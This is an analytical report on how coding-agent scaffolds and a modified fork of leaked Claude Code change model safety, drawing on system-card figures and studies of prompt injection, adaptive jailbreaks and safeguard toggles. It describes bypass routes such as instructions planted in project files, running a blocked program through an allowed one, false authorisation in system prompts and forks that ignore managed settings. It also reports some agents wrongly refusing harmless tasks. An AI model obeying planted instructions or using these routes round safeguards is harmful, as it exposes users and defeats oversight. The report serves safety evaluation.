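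Changes in the test can move a score by as much as the differences between most of the newer models, so comparisons between rows of the table are uncertain. Opus 4.8 was already on sale at the end of June, yet by late July its refusal rate had fallen by 6 points and its success on dual-use and harmless requests had risen from 94.84% to 99.82%. Anthropic attributes such differences to "evaluation updates". In one known earlier update, for the Mythos 5 card, it replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the model that grades the answers.

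The scores of Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, by contrast, are identical to two decimal places from one card to the next. Anthropic probably copied them instead of running the test again. If so, the Opus 5 card compares results from different versions of the test, and its ranking of the models means little.

Anthropic describes the agent tests in the Mythos 5 card as measuring "the behavior of the model itself". It tested Mythos 5 rather than Fable 5, which is the same model with server classifiers that may block a request first. But the tests used the Claude Code system prompt, so the 90.25% result still includes help from the scaffold's text.

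In September 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again two versions of one model. The *System Card* reports that the model refuses malicious coding and computer-use requests at rates "comparable to recent Claude models".

### Are safeguards moving into the weights?

If training gradually replaces the protection that security prompts provide, a leaked scaffold matters less with each new model. Some of Anthropic's results are consistent with this.

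The February test is the best evidence because it used the same prompts on all four models, with the security text on and off. Without the text, the refusal rate rose with each release, from 63% for Sonnet 4.5 to 69% for Haiku 4.5, 78% for Opus 4.5 and 83% for Opus 4.6. The text added 32 points for Sonnet 4.5, then 27, 20 and 16 for the later models. However, the two newest models are also from Anthropic's larger Opus line, so size may explain part of the trend.

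A second sign is that refusals of the 150 coding requests, tested without safeguards, rose from 89.3% for Sonnet 4 to 98.7% for Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic, which credited better safety training. Later models refused all or nearly all of the requests, so the test could soon show little or no further improvement.

The third is the file reminder. Anthropic found that it gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview no additional protection, and now applies it only to models that it helps. But by then Anthropic was running the test with the system prompt on, and that prompt also warns against improving malicious code. The models may have learned to check files without the reminder, or the system prompt may have been enough on its own.

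Another test provides a longer record of how the models behave without mitigations. Anthropic asks them to carry out 112 harmful computer tasks, using tools that work through the screen or the command line. The tasks cover surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse such as fake reviews. Anthropic reports using the same tasks from Opus 4.5 onwards, so the results are easier to compare across models than those for Claude Code.

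| Model line | Harmful computer tasks refused, without mitigations |
|---|---|
| Opus | 88.39% (4.5), 88.34% (4.6), 81.70% (4.8), 93.75% (5) |
| Sonnet | 86.08% (4.5), 84.82% (4.6), 84.68% (5) |
| Mythos | 93.75% (Preview), 85.71% (5) |

Scores did not rise steadily from one model to the next. The Sonnet models stayed level, the Opus models fell and then recovered, and Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview. With 112 tasks, gaps of a few points are not meaningful, but steady progress from 2025 to July 2026 should have been visible. Most of these tasks are not about malware, so training may still have improved refusals in coding without improving them here.

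The results were different for safeguards that protect the user. Anthropic uses an automated attacker called Shade, from the security company Gray Swan, to plant hostile instructions in coding tasks. In Anthropic's February results, with the models reasoning at length before they answered and no added safeguards, a single attack succeeded 18.3% of the time against Sonnet 4.5, 0.3% against Opus 4.5 and never against Opus 4.6. Added safeguards cut the rate for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.6%, while Opus 4.6 was already at zero without them. Training seems to have replaced an external safeguard in this test, but how well a model resists attacks on its own depends on the attacker as well as the model. Anthropic later tested Opus 4.8 against an attacker trained on newer models, and 7.03% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 2.09% with them.

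For malicious coding, results from September 2025 to February 2026 moderately support the idea. The published figures from Mythos Preview to Opus 5 can't confirm or refute it because they don't include results with the scaffold safeguards off. Anthropic still applies the system prompt by default, which suggests that it doesn't yet rely on the model's weights alone.

### The same models with and without the claude.ai prompt

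Anthropic still publishes results with and without a system prompt for ordinary conversation. The Opus 5 card compares the model on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, with the same model on the API, which developers use to send requests directly. The model gets a system prompt with safety instructions on claude.ai and no system prompt in the API test. Anthropic's production server-side monitoring was off in both.

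On single harmful requests, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages, Opus 5 gave harmless answers 96.34% of the time on the API and 98.54% on claude.ai. Harmful answers were therefore 60% less common on claude.ai (1.46% compared with 3.66%). This time the safety text also slightly increased wrongful refusals of harmless requests, from 0.09% to 0.47%.

In longer conversations, where a simulated user steers the model step by step towards harm, the effect varied a great deal by subject:

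- On child safety, appropriate behavior rose from 86% of conversations to 99%.
- On suicide and self-harm, it rose from 69% to 90%, with a margin of error of 9 points on each figure.
- On election integrity, it was 91% both times.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported a larger rise on suicide and self-harm, from 60% to 94%. As in the Claude Code tests, the text helped most with some of the dangers that emerge gradually and added little where the model already did well.

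This comparison is less controlled than the Claude Code one. Opus 5 always reasons before it answers on claude.ai, while the API figures average runs with and without reasoning, so the system prompt may not account for the whole difference. The tests also don't involve coding tools. But they confirm that text outside the weights still changes how often models from the second half of 2026 help with something harmful.

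The tests also show why safeguard instructions in prompts won't simply disappear as training improves. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model sometimes suggested physically uncomfortable substitutes for self-harm, and it added an instruction against this to the claude.ai prompt. With Mythos 5, Anthropic used the prompt to reduce faults in conversations about eating disorders and called a fix in the weights "a consideration for future training". A company can edit a prompt shortly before a release, while training takes longer. Training may build old instructions into the weights, but each new model can have faults that require new instructions. Anthropic encourages developers who use the API to add comparable safeguards, but someone who builds or modifies a scaffold can ignore that advice.

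Other developers do not appear to have published a comparable test of the same model with and without the scaffold's security text. The evidence therefore comes only from Anthropic, which tested its own models and used another of its models to grade them. That grader may share blind spots with the models it grades. Anthropic also has an interest in good results, though it did publish the covert score on which Sonnet 4.5 did worse than its predecessor.

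### A user who keeps trying

The Claude Code tests use a fixed list of prompts, so they don't cover someone seeking malware who rewords a request after a refusal, splits it into innocent-looking parts or argues with the model. Such a person can also submit the same request again.

If Opus 4.6 without the security prompts had the same 16.8% chance of accepting each of the 49 requests on every run, a user who tried one request ten times would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.832¹⁰, or about 84%. With the prompts on, and a chance of 0.41% per run, that probability would be about 4%. If the model's failures were instead concentrated in nine of the requests, repeating any of the other forty would hardly help the user. The published totals fit both cases, so the security prompts could lower a persistent user's chance of success by much more than 16 percentage points, or by about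 that much.

A refusal rate doesn't measure harm either. When the model didn't refuse, it may have produced malware that doesn't work. Outside the test, Anthropic's server classifiers and account bans might still have stopped the user.

A person who controls the scaffold can also write a new system prompt, falsely stating that the user is an authorised security tester or ordering the model to comply. Newer models are not always better at resisting this. Anthropic noted a minor regression in Sonnet 5's resistance to harmful system prompts, and found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. In the published "off" condition, where the prompt had no security text, Opus 4.6's refusal rate was 83.20%. A hostile prompt could push refusals below that level.

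## Independent tests that change the scaffold but not the model

Outside researchers have tested many more scaffolds with comparisons like Anthropic's on-and-off tests. They keep the model the same and change one scaffold setting, swap one scaffold for another, or add a scaffold to a model that had none. Any systematic difference in behavior then comes from the scaffold.

### Ten mechanisms in forty scaffolds

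Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, began with a survey of 40 coding scaffolds, 27 of which they classed as open source. They looked for ten mechanisms:

- Network isolation blocks connections that nobody has approved.
- A command allowlist names the commands that may run, or may run without a prompt.
- A command denylist blocks commands known to be dangerous.
- Path restrictions confine the agent to certain folders.
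- Read-only mode stops it from making lasting changes.
- Tool permissions limit which outside tools it can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data.
- Project trust decides whether the scaffold loads the settings and instructions that come with a project.
- Injection filters mark or remove suspicious instructions in what the agent reads.
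- Audit logs record what happened.
- Auto-approve removes a safeguard instead of adding one.

Two people and three language models rated all 400 combinations of forty scaffolds and ten mechanisms, using documentation and, where they had it, source code. They confirmed that the mechanism existed in 205 combinations and was absent in 83, and could not settle the other 112. Where the mechanism existed, it was off until the user enabled it in 109 combinations, on but possible to switch off in 64, and on with no way to switch it off in 32.

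The 109 that are off by default include auto-approve in 26 scaffolds, which is safer left off until the user chooses it. Excluding auto-approve, the survey confirmed 175 safeguards, of which 83 (47%) are off by default. Some of those defaults are reasonable. For example, read-only mode is off in 30 of the 31 scaffolds that have it, since an agent that cannot edit files is of little use for most programming.

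The leak allowed Zhu and colleagues to rate Claude Code from its source for this survey. They used a public mirror of the leaked code and counted Claude Code among the open-source scaffolds. They could not determine the rating in 16% of the cells for that group, compared with 53% for the closed scaffolds.

### Switching the safeguards on and off

Zhu and colleagues then tested nine of the ten mechanisms, all but audit logs, in six scaffolds: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Qwen Code and gptme. All six ran GLM-5.2, a non-Anthropic model. The 2,500 trials used 23 coding tasks in which the user made an honest request in a hostile environment. In one task, the user asks the agent to improve how a job scheduler retries failed jobs, and the project's maintenance notes falsely list emptying the job queue as a necessary step.

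After each trial, a program checked what had happened, such as whether the queue was empty. An agent that claimed to have refused but had already done the damage got no credit. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's intended effects that occurred, and task success is the share of checks on the user's requirements that passed.

The table shows results for the eight mechanisms that more than one scaffold could switch on and off. For approval requests, "without" means auto-approve was on.

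| Safeguard | Attack success, without → with | Task success, without → with | Attack success in Claude Code, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval requests | 95.6% → 29.2% | 95.4% → 77.1% | 100% → 43.3% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% | 100% → 0% |
| Command allowlist | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% | 100% → 23.3% |
| Command denylist | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% | 40.0% → 5.0% |
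| Path restrictions | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% | 97.5% → 97.5% |
| MCP tool permissions | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% | 81.7% → 66.7% |
| Project trust | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% | 66.7% → 50.0% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% | 15.0% → 0% |

Auto-approve had the largest effect, raising attack success from 29.2% to 95.6% and task success from 77.1% to 95.4%. The extra task success came almost entirely from gptme, Qwen Code and Copilot. In Claude Code, attack success rose from 43.3% to 100% while task success fell from 94.6% to 93.8%, so users took on much more risk for no measurable gain. This is a warning for anyone who installs a copy with looser settings, such as claw-code, which reimplements Claude Code with permissive defaults.

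In these trials, a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered the approval requests in place of a human, using fixed criteria. A tired person might be less careful, and Anthropic's finding that users accept 93% of approval prompts suggests that many people hardly read them. But most prompts in daily work concern harmless actions, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show how people respond to a dangerous one. The 29.2% is the result for one attentive reviewer, and real users could do better or worse.

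With the same reviewer and approval requests on, attack success was 0% in Qwen Code and 81.7% in Codex. The scaffolds probably differ in which actions they submit for approval, and the reviewer can refuse only the actions submitted to it.

Network isolation nearly eliminated the attacks it was tested on, but it lowered task success by 24.5 percentage points. Almost all of that loss (161 of 162 checks) came from steps that needed the network, such as downloading a library, so a user whose work stays on one machine would lose much less. Command allowlists lowered attack success by 48.1 points and task success by only 1.5, but half of the attacks still worked. In one trial, Qwen Code blocked a forbidden program, and the agent then ran it through Python, which was on the allowlist.

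The attacker achieved 39 of 40 intended effects in Claude Code both with and without its path restrictions. In Codex, the equivalent setting reduced the attacker's successes from 40 of 40 to none. Codex enforces the limit with an operating-system sandbox, which also restricts any script the agent starts. If the Claude Code setting relied on permission rules instead, a script could write where the agent's own file tools could not. Zhu and colleagues do not say whether this was the cause. Whatever the cause, a fork of Claude Code without the path restrictions would have done no worse in this test.

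Eight of the nine mechanisms tested in Claude Code could be turned off through ordinary settings, so disabling them doesn't require a modified copy. The ninth, its injection filter, had no setting to turn it off.

Every trial contained an attack, so these percentages are not rates for everyday use. They also can't be added together, because Zhu and colleagues tested each safeguard on its own tasks and changed only one at a time. A stripped fork may lose several safeguards at once, including some that would have made up for each other's loss.

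### One model in two commercial scaffolds

Testing a single model can't show whether a stronger one would have noticed the attacks without help. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested seven models in four scaffolds. They asked each agent to set up a software project whose files led it towards untrusted or unsafe packages, and counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing anything.

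For each of two attacks, independent testers ran the same Claude model on identical files in Claude Code and in Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent. Opus 4.8 caught the first attack in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. Sonnet 4.6 caught the second in 0 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 10 of 10 in Copilot CLI. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance, and each favors a different scaffold, so neither scaffold is simply safer.

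Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause before it runs a command, which gives the model time to act on any warning signs it has detected. They attribute the second to security guidance in Copilot CLI's system prompt. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment swapped whole commercial scaffolds, which differ in many other ways. The pause wasn't enough on its own. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 caught the first attack in only 3 of 10 runs, and Haiku 4.5 never caught it.

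They also tested security text in the prompt and found that it helped only against the danger it named. With three OpenAI models in Codex, increasingly specific warnings about package names and sources raised detection of a hidden untrusted source from 0% to 93%. The same warnings did nothing against package versions with known security flaws. Sonnet 4.6 went from catching 2 of 10 to all 10 when the prompt told it to check versions as well.

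The models evidently had knowledge of the flaws but didn't use it until the text included instructions to. If this holds for Claude Code's security prompts, deleting them would mostly weaken the agent against the specific dangers they mention.

### Harmful requests inside a scaffold

The tests so far involved honest users. When the user seeks harm, the important question is whether the model still refuses inside a scaffold.

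Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first with no scaffold and then inside five scaffolds built for scientific research. They sent the requests directly, reworded in two fixed ways, and through an adaptive attack, in which a program keeps rewriting a request based on the model's earlier replies. A request counted as successful if any of three answers to it was harmful. The table gives the share of successful requests, with the lowest and highest results among the five scaffolds.

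| Model | Direct, bare | Direct, in scaffolds | Adaptive attack, bare | Adaptive attack, in scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 2–72% | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 4–50% | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 8–28% | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2–4% | 2% | 8–30% |

The most striking result is for GPT-5.5, where the adaptive attack succeeded on 2% of requests to the bare model and on 38 to 60% inside the scaffolds. But 2% is a strangely low starting point, because one of the fixed rewordings succeeded on 26% of requests to the same bare model. An attacker who used whichever method worked best would have about doubled their success rate, from 26% to between 52% and 60%, depending on the scaffold. That is a much smaller increase than with the adaptive attack alone. Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once for each combination, so nobody knows how much its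 results vary.

The effect on safety varied by scaffold. CACTUS lowered the success rate of the adaptive attack on GPT-5.2 from 56% to 36%, and STELLA left the success rate of direct requests about the same for all four models. DrugAgent was the worst, raising the success rate of direct requests by 70 percentage points with GPT-5.2, 46 with GPT-5.5, 18 with GPT-5.6-Luna and 0 with GPT-6-Luna. Newer models may be better at continuing to refuse inside an unfamiliar scaffold. However, GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused only 9% of direct requests inside DrugAgent, so most of its harmless answers must have had some other cause, such as bad chemistry.

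Lee and colleagues could not find which part of the scaffold was responsible for the weaker refusals. The adaptive attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 was 54% with the full STELLA scaffold, 52% without its external tools and 56% without its memory. With Biomni, a third scaffold, removing the tools raised the rate from 56% to 60%. The remaining candidates are the instructions, the repeated calls to the model and the way the scaffold combines them. A scaffold with no hostile purpose can therefore weaken refusals, and its author may not know why.

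A much larger study found little effect from some scaffolds. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored 60,112 answers from six models, with and without three kinds of scaffold:

- In a ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, much as a coding agent does. Safety scores fell by 0.8 points.
- In a multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer and the first may revise it. Scores also fell by 0.8 points.
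- In a map-reduce scaffold, the model splits a question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results. Scores fell by 7.3 points.

The first two changes are within the 2-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as too small to matter. The third may reflect how the test was built more than how safe the models were. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and splitting them into separate calls usually left out the answer options. In a follow-up experiment, asking the same safety questions with and without answer options changed scores by about 5 to 20 points.

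The averages also hide large differences between models. On questions that test whether a model just agrees with the user, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Gringras measured social bias, truthfulness, flattery and whether models refuse the right requests. The only tools were a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, so no agent could do real damage. The results suggest that a simple loop doesn't by itself impair a model's judgement. They cannot show whether a model that refuses to write malware in a chat will also refuse inside a coding scaffold.

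### Scaffold safeguards that depend on the weights

Other researchers have added scaffolds designed to make a model safer. Like Anthropic's security prompts, these scaffolds helped some models more than others, though some of the evidence is weak.

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a safety prompt and a refusal tool, a command that ends the task and states why. Their method, MOSAIC, also includes training for open-weight models, but for GPT-4o and GPT-5 they changed only the scaffold. They tested both on AgentHarm, a benchmark that scores how much of each harmful task an agent with tools completes, from 0 to 1.

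| | GPT-4o, before → after | GPT-5, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 0% → 92% | 0% → 91% |
| Average harm score, all harmful tasks | 0.31 → 0.07 | 0.11 → 0.06 |
| Average harm score, tasks not refused | 0.31 → 0.67 | 0.11 → 0.57 |
| Harmless tasks refused | 0% → 19% | 0% → 24% |

Total harm fell by 77% for GPT-4o, but the tasks that still went through scored as more harmful. This is probably because the mix of tasks changed, not because the refusal tool backfired. Before the tool was added, the average covered every task, including many that GPT-4o did badly or only in part. Afterwards it covered only the 8% that GPT-4o didn't refuse. Agarwal and colleagues think these were mostly tasks the model didn't recognise as harmful, and so carried out in full.

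For GPT-5, the rise in refusals overstates the benefit. Its refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from 0% to 91%, but its harm score only fell from 0.11 to 0.06. The model must already have been failing or avoiding most of the harmful steps in ways the test didn't count as refusals.

A refusal tool gives the model a clear way to act on a judgement, but the judgement comes from the weights. If the model doesn't classify a task as harmful, it won't use the tool. It can also misclassify harmless tasks as harmful, as it did with about a fifth of the harmless tasks.

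Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, seem to offer more direct evidence. They designed a gate that keeps a running risk score and interrupts the agent when the score gets too high, and tested it with seven models on 208 AgentHarm scenarios. It raised refusals only for the two models that already refused more than 80% of the scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 84.1% to 90.9%, and GPT-OSS-120B from 95.5% to 100%. The other five had refused less than 7%, and none changed by more than 0.6 points. Almohammadi and colleagues conclude that the gate amplifies a model's safety training and cannot replace it.

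There are good reasons to doubt the result for those five. The researchers applied the gate to recordings of what the models had already done. They tested most of the models in plain chat, without the tools that AgentHarm is designed around. They identified refusals by searching the replies for phrases such as "I cannot", so a model that answered "I do not have access to those tools" counted as complying. The gate's score builds up over many steps, so a single chat reply also gives it little data. For one model, the refusal rate fell slightly, which a gate that can only block should never cause.

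Another study tested one of the same five models, Gemma 4 31B, and got very different results. Almohammadi and colleagues recorded the model as refusing 6.8% of harmful tasks. Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, found that it responded unsafely to only 10.2% of attacks with no scaffold. The two sets of requests differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap. The gate study's low refusal rates are probably due in large part to its counting method.

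Khan and colleagues, who work at Intel, built a safety scaffold called Enmo. It scans each request for signs of harm, adds matching guidance to the prompt, marks outside documents as untrusted data and can replace a dangerous answer with a refusal. They ran six models on 225 attacks with and without it:

| Model | Unsafe responses, no scaffold | Unsafe responses, with Enmo | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
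| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 12.9% | 7.1% | 0.035 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2% | 3.6% | 0.036 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 4.4% | 0.238 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.210 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.0% | 4.9% | 0.648 |

Only the two models with the most unsafe responses improved significantly. Khan and colleagues ran 18 significance tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, so about one would reach significance by chance.

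The reported difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 was not significant (p = 0.210), but the study was too small to settle whether Enmo helped. The percentages correspond to 9 unsafe responses without Enmo and 2 with it. A paired test on those counts alone would give a p-value of 0.07 or less, so the reported value probably covers the harmless requests in the test as well.

Enmo helped the weakest models most, while the gate helped only the strongest. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "weak" means something different in each study. The weakest models in the Enmo study still behaved safely on about nine attacks in ten, while the five models in the gate study appeared to comply with nearly everything. Scaffold safeguards may help most when a model can recognise harm but does so unreliably. A model that already refuses nearly everything harmful has little left to gain, and one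 that never refuses may not recognise harm well enough for the safeguards to help. Enmo's results give some support to the first part of this explanation, but the claim about models that never refuse rests mainly on the doubtful half of the gate study.

Text in a scaffold can also make a model less safe. When Enmo's scan found no sign of harm, the scaffold added text saying so and encouraging the model to complete the task, in order to reduce needless refusals. But attackers could disguise a harmful request to get it past the scan, and the model would then receive false reassurance. On disguised requests, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed no harmful tool tasks without a scaffold and 16% with Enmo, while MAI Code 1.1 Flash went from 12% to 28%. After Khan and colleagues reworded the reassurance, the rates with Enmo fell to 0% and 8%. Each rate comes from only 25 tasks, but the results suggest that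 someone who edits a scaffold's prompt to make an agent more obliging could weaken its safeguards without changing any security instructions.

Changing the model while keeping the scaffold matters just as much. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) compared Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol in the Codex scaffold. Both passed 97.2% of the tasks that measured only ability, but their attack success rates were 39.3 points apart. The study also found that the scaffold affects stronger models more than weaker ones. Bagmar and Saraf's results for the first attack fit this finding. Opus 4.8 gained a great deal from Claude Code, while Haiku 4.5 caught nothing with the same scaffold.

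### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the studies disappears once they are sorted by who the attacker is. Zhu and colleagues planted their attacks in files and tools, as did Bagmar and Saraf, so the user was the victim, which is the situation permission checks are meant for. Zhu and colleagues deliberately left out hostile users, so the rise to 95.6% under auto-approve doesn't measure how easily a criminal could get malware from the same agent. Lee and colleagues and the AgentHarm tests come closer to measuring that, but they cover chemistry, fraud, harassment and other misuse as well as hacking.

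The tests also changed different parts of the scaffold. Switching off one setting in Claude Code leaves the rest of the scaffold in place, while moving a model from Claude Code to Copilot CLI changes the prompt, the tools and the approval process together. Lee and colleagues went from no scaffold to a complete one designed for chemistry or biology, which there was little reason to expect would preserve refusals. MOSAIC and Enmo were built for safety, so they show what a good scaffold can add. Stripping a fork removes safeguards that Anthropic designed for its own models, and none of these tests made quite the same change.

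The choice of what to count also matters. Refusals are easy to detect but are a poor stand-in for harm. GPT-5's refusals, for example, rose by 91 points while its harm score fell by 0.05. Judging answers by their content is better, but most of these studies used another language model as the judge. Zhu and colleagues checked the state of the machine after each trial, which is the most reliable of these methods. It works well for deleted files and leaked credentials, but is harder to apply to a request for malware, where somebody must decide whether the code would work.

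### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares a leaked scaffold with a fork stripped of its safeguards. Zhu and colleagues came closest by testing Claude Code with individual protections on and off. But they used settings that any user can change, ran a model that Anthropic didn't make, and didn't change the security prompts. In its own tests, Anthropic removed security prompts and kept everything else.

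A direct test would start from the March snapshot of Claude Code and make four versions:

1. the snapshot unchanged;
2. the snapshot without its security prompts;
3. the snapshot without its permission checks and sandbox;
4. the snapshot without any of these.

The fourth version is necessary because the prompts and the checks may stop some of the same attacks. Suppose the attack success rate rises by 10 percentage points without the prompts, 20 without the checks, and 60 without both. Adding the results of the two separate tests would suggest a rise of 30 points, half the real figure.

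All four versions should run the same Claude model, and then a model from another company, because a copied scaffold can connect to either. Each version would get three sets of tasks. The first would be honest requests in projects with hostile files. The second would be honest requests with no attacker, in which the agent could still make a serious mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder. The third would be malicious requests, both open and disguised, from a user who can try again after a refusal. Testers should also run the malicious requests through a small public scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent, which would show whether a stripped Claude Code gives an attacker anything that free software doesn't.

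For this comparison, real people should answer the approval requests, because their value depends on how carefully someone reads them. The researchers would have to record blocks by Anthropic's servers separately to avoid mistaking them for refusals by the model. They would also need far more than the 49 malicious prompts in Anthropic's February test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 95% to 90% at the usual 5% significance level, they would have to test each version on about 430 different prompts, and repeating a few dozen many times would not be a substitute.

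## Modified forks of the leaked code

Less than three hours after Chaofan Shou announced the leak, a developer with the username paoloanzn opened a GitHub repository for free-code, an altered version of Claude Code. Ecosyste.ms' *free-code* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of open-source projects, gives the time as 11:11 UTC on 31 March. It also preserves the developer's description: "All telemetry removed, security-prompt guardrails stripped, all experimental features enabled."

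free-code is a modified fork, a copy of the leaked code that someone has changed and published. The author worked on it in public for little more than a day. As of 23 April, the last change dated from 1 April, and the page carried a notice about a pending change of ownership.

### What the author claims to have removed

The project's README, the page that introduces it to users, survives in several copies. The GitHub user win4r republished an early version in *free-code*, and Pkg Stats' *@quantum-ai/free-code* (2026) shows a later one. Both describe changes to security prompts, telemetry and experimental features.

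The free-code README lists the removed security prompts as "hardcoded refusal patterns", blocks of instructions about "cyber risk", and security settings that Anthropic's servers push to the program. The refusal patterns and the cyber-risk instructions may be largely the same text, since Claude Code's policy on misuse is only a few lines long. That policy was the one scaffold safeguard that mainly protected other people from the user, and free-code no longer has it if the README is accurate.

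The pushed settings are managed settings rather than prompts, and a company can use them to ban `bypassPermissions`. An employee could escape that ban by installing a fork that ignores them. The README doesn't specify whether free-code ignores only settings from Anthropic's servers or also settings files that an administrator has put on the machine.

Removing telemetry is mostly a privacy measure, but it also reduces safety. According to the README, free-code disables all outgoing reports, including those that use OpenTelemetry, a common telemetry standard. A company whose staff used the fork might therefore have no log of the agent's permission decisions. Anthropic would also lose some information, though it would still receive every request the fork sent to Anthropic's servers.

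The fork still reads feature flags on the user's machine, but its README doesn't specify whether it also fetches new values from Anthropic. If the fork doesn't fetch them, Anthropic's remote switch for turning off `bypassPermissions` has no effect on it.

The author counted 88 feature flags in the source and enabled the 54 that compile. One of these, for "classifier-assisted bash permission decisions", is apparently meant to add a check on shell commands. It probably does nothing unless the author also wrote a working classifier, because the leaked source contains only a dummy version. Other flags let the agent start tasks on a schedule or take instructions remotely from a code editor, which gives it more chances to act while nobody is watching. Verdent, a company with its own coding agent, warns in a blog post about free-code that some of these features may be incomplete or interact in unexpected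 ways.

### What free-code probably kept

Neither version of the README mentions removing permission rules, approval prompts or the sandbox. These safeguards probably still work as they did in version 2.1.88, since the author lists only three categories of changes. The flag for permission decisions also suggests this, because it would be useless in a program that never asked for permission. So in Manual mode, free-code should still ask before it deletes `~/photos-2019`.

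The author could not change the weights or Anthropic's servers, and acknowledges in the README that "the model's own safety training still applies".

Safeguards that free-code kept can still become less reliable over time. Verdent points out that the fork does not receive Anthropic's updates. If someone finds a way around the permission checks from March, Anthropic can repair the official program, but free-code's users stay exposed until somebody repairs the fork.

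All of this is based on the author's description. No outside reviewer appears to have published a review of free-code's code, and Verdent's post relies on the README. Comparing the code line by line with the leaked snapshot would show which instructions are missing and whether the permission checks are intact, but finding out how a model behaves without those instructions would require a test.

Each copy would also need its own comparison, because anyone can change the code and leave the README as it was. For instance, the package on Pkg Stats has free-code's README, which doesn't explain why the package is version 2.1.95 when the leaked program was 2.1.88.

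### What "guardrails removed" means

The project's slogan is "All injected security-prompt guardrails removed" in win4r's copy and "All guardrails removed" in a copy from 6 April, which Ecosyste.ms also catalogued. The README contradicts the shorter slogan, since the model's training still applies and the list of changes doesn't include the permission system.

Verdent makes the strongest case that the slogan overstates the change. Because a fork cannot alter Claude's weights, it concludes that "the model's behavior is not meaningfully different" and that free-code cannot change how the model responds.

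The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model's answer depends on its input as well as its weights, and a security prompt is part of the input. The later README lists three Claude models, including Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's February test, Opus 4.6 refused 83% of malicious requests without such prompts and nearly all of them with the prompts. Removing the prompts therefore leaves most refusals in place, as Verdent would expect, but not all of them.

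Those figures may not apply exactly to free-code. The README doesn't mention the file reminder in Anthropic's test, so the fork may still send it. The instructions the author deleted may also differ from the ones Anthropic tested. Judging by Anthropic's results, removing the prompts should matter most for covert requests, such as a routine-sounding task on a file that turns out to be malware.

The author describes the deleted text as a restriction on Claude "beyond what the model itself enforces", which suggests that removing it gives users more freedom. That may be wrong for legitimate security work, because the prompts slightly raised success on such tasks in Anthropic's tests. A penetration tester who installs free-code to avoid needless refusals could get slightly more of them.

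"Security prompts removed" fairly describes free-code if its README is accurate. The claims that all guardrails were removed and that nothing meaningful has changed are both false.

### The same fork with different models

The early README named only Anthropic's own service as a source of models. The later one lists five: Anthropic, OpenAI, and the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Foundry. Another fork, OpenClaude, also connects to models on the user's own computer. What remains after a safeguard disappears from the scaffold depends heavily on this choice. Suppose someone asks for ransomware:

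- With free-code and Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's service, the request meets Claude's trained refusals and Anthropic's server-side checks. Ransomware is among the uses that Anthropic blocks by default and without exemptions, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*.
- With free-code and the same model on Amazon Bedrock, the weights are the same, but the server-side arrangements may differ. Anthropic at least offers its program for verified security professionals on different terms there.
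- With free-code and GPT-5.4, nothing of Anthropic's stands in the way except whatever the fork has kept. The request meets OpenAI's training and OpenAI's servers.
- With OpenClaude and Llama 3.3 on the user's own machine, there is no provider's server to check the request. The user also has the weights and can retrain them to refuse less.

Anthropic wrote its security prompts for Claude, and nobody appears to have measured their effect on GPT or Llama models inside a Claude Code fork. The benefit of similar prompts varied widely between models in other scaffolds, so it may differ between Claude and these models too.

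A fork without security prompts can therefore be harder to misuse than one that has them. When free-code is connected to Claude, the model still refuses most malicious requests, and Anthropic can block the rest. A fork that keeps all of Anthropic's security text but runs a weakly trained local model lacks both protections. People could already run such models in open scaffolds before the leak.

### OpenClaude

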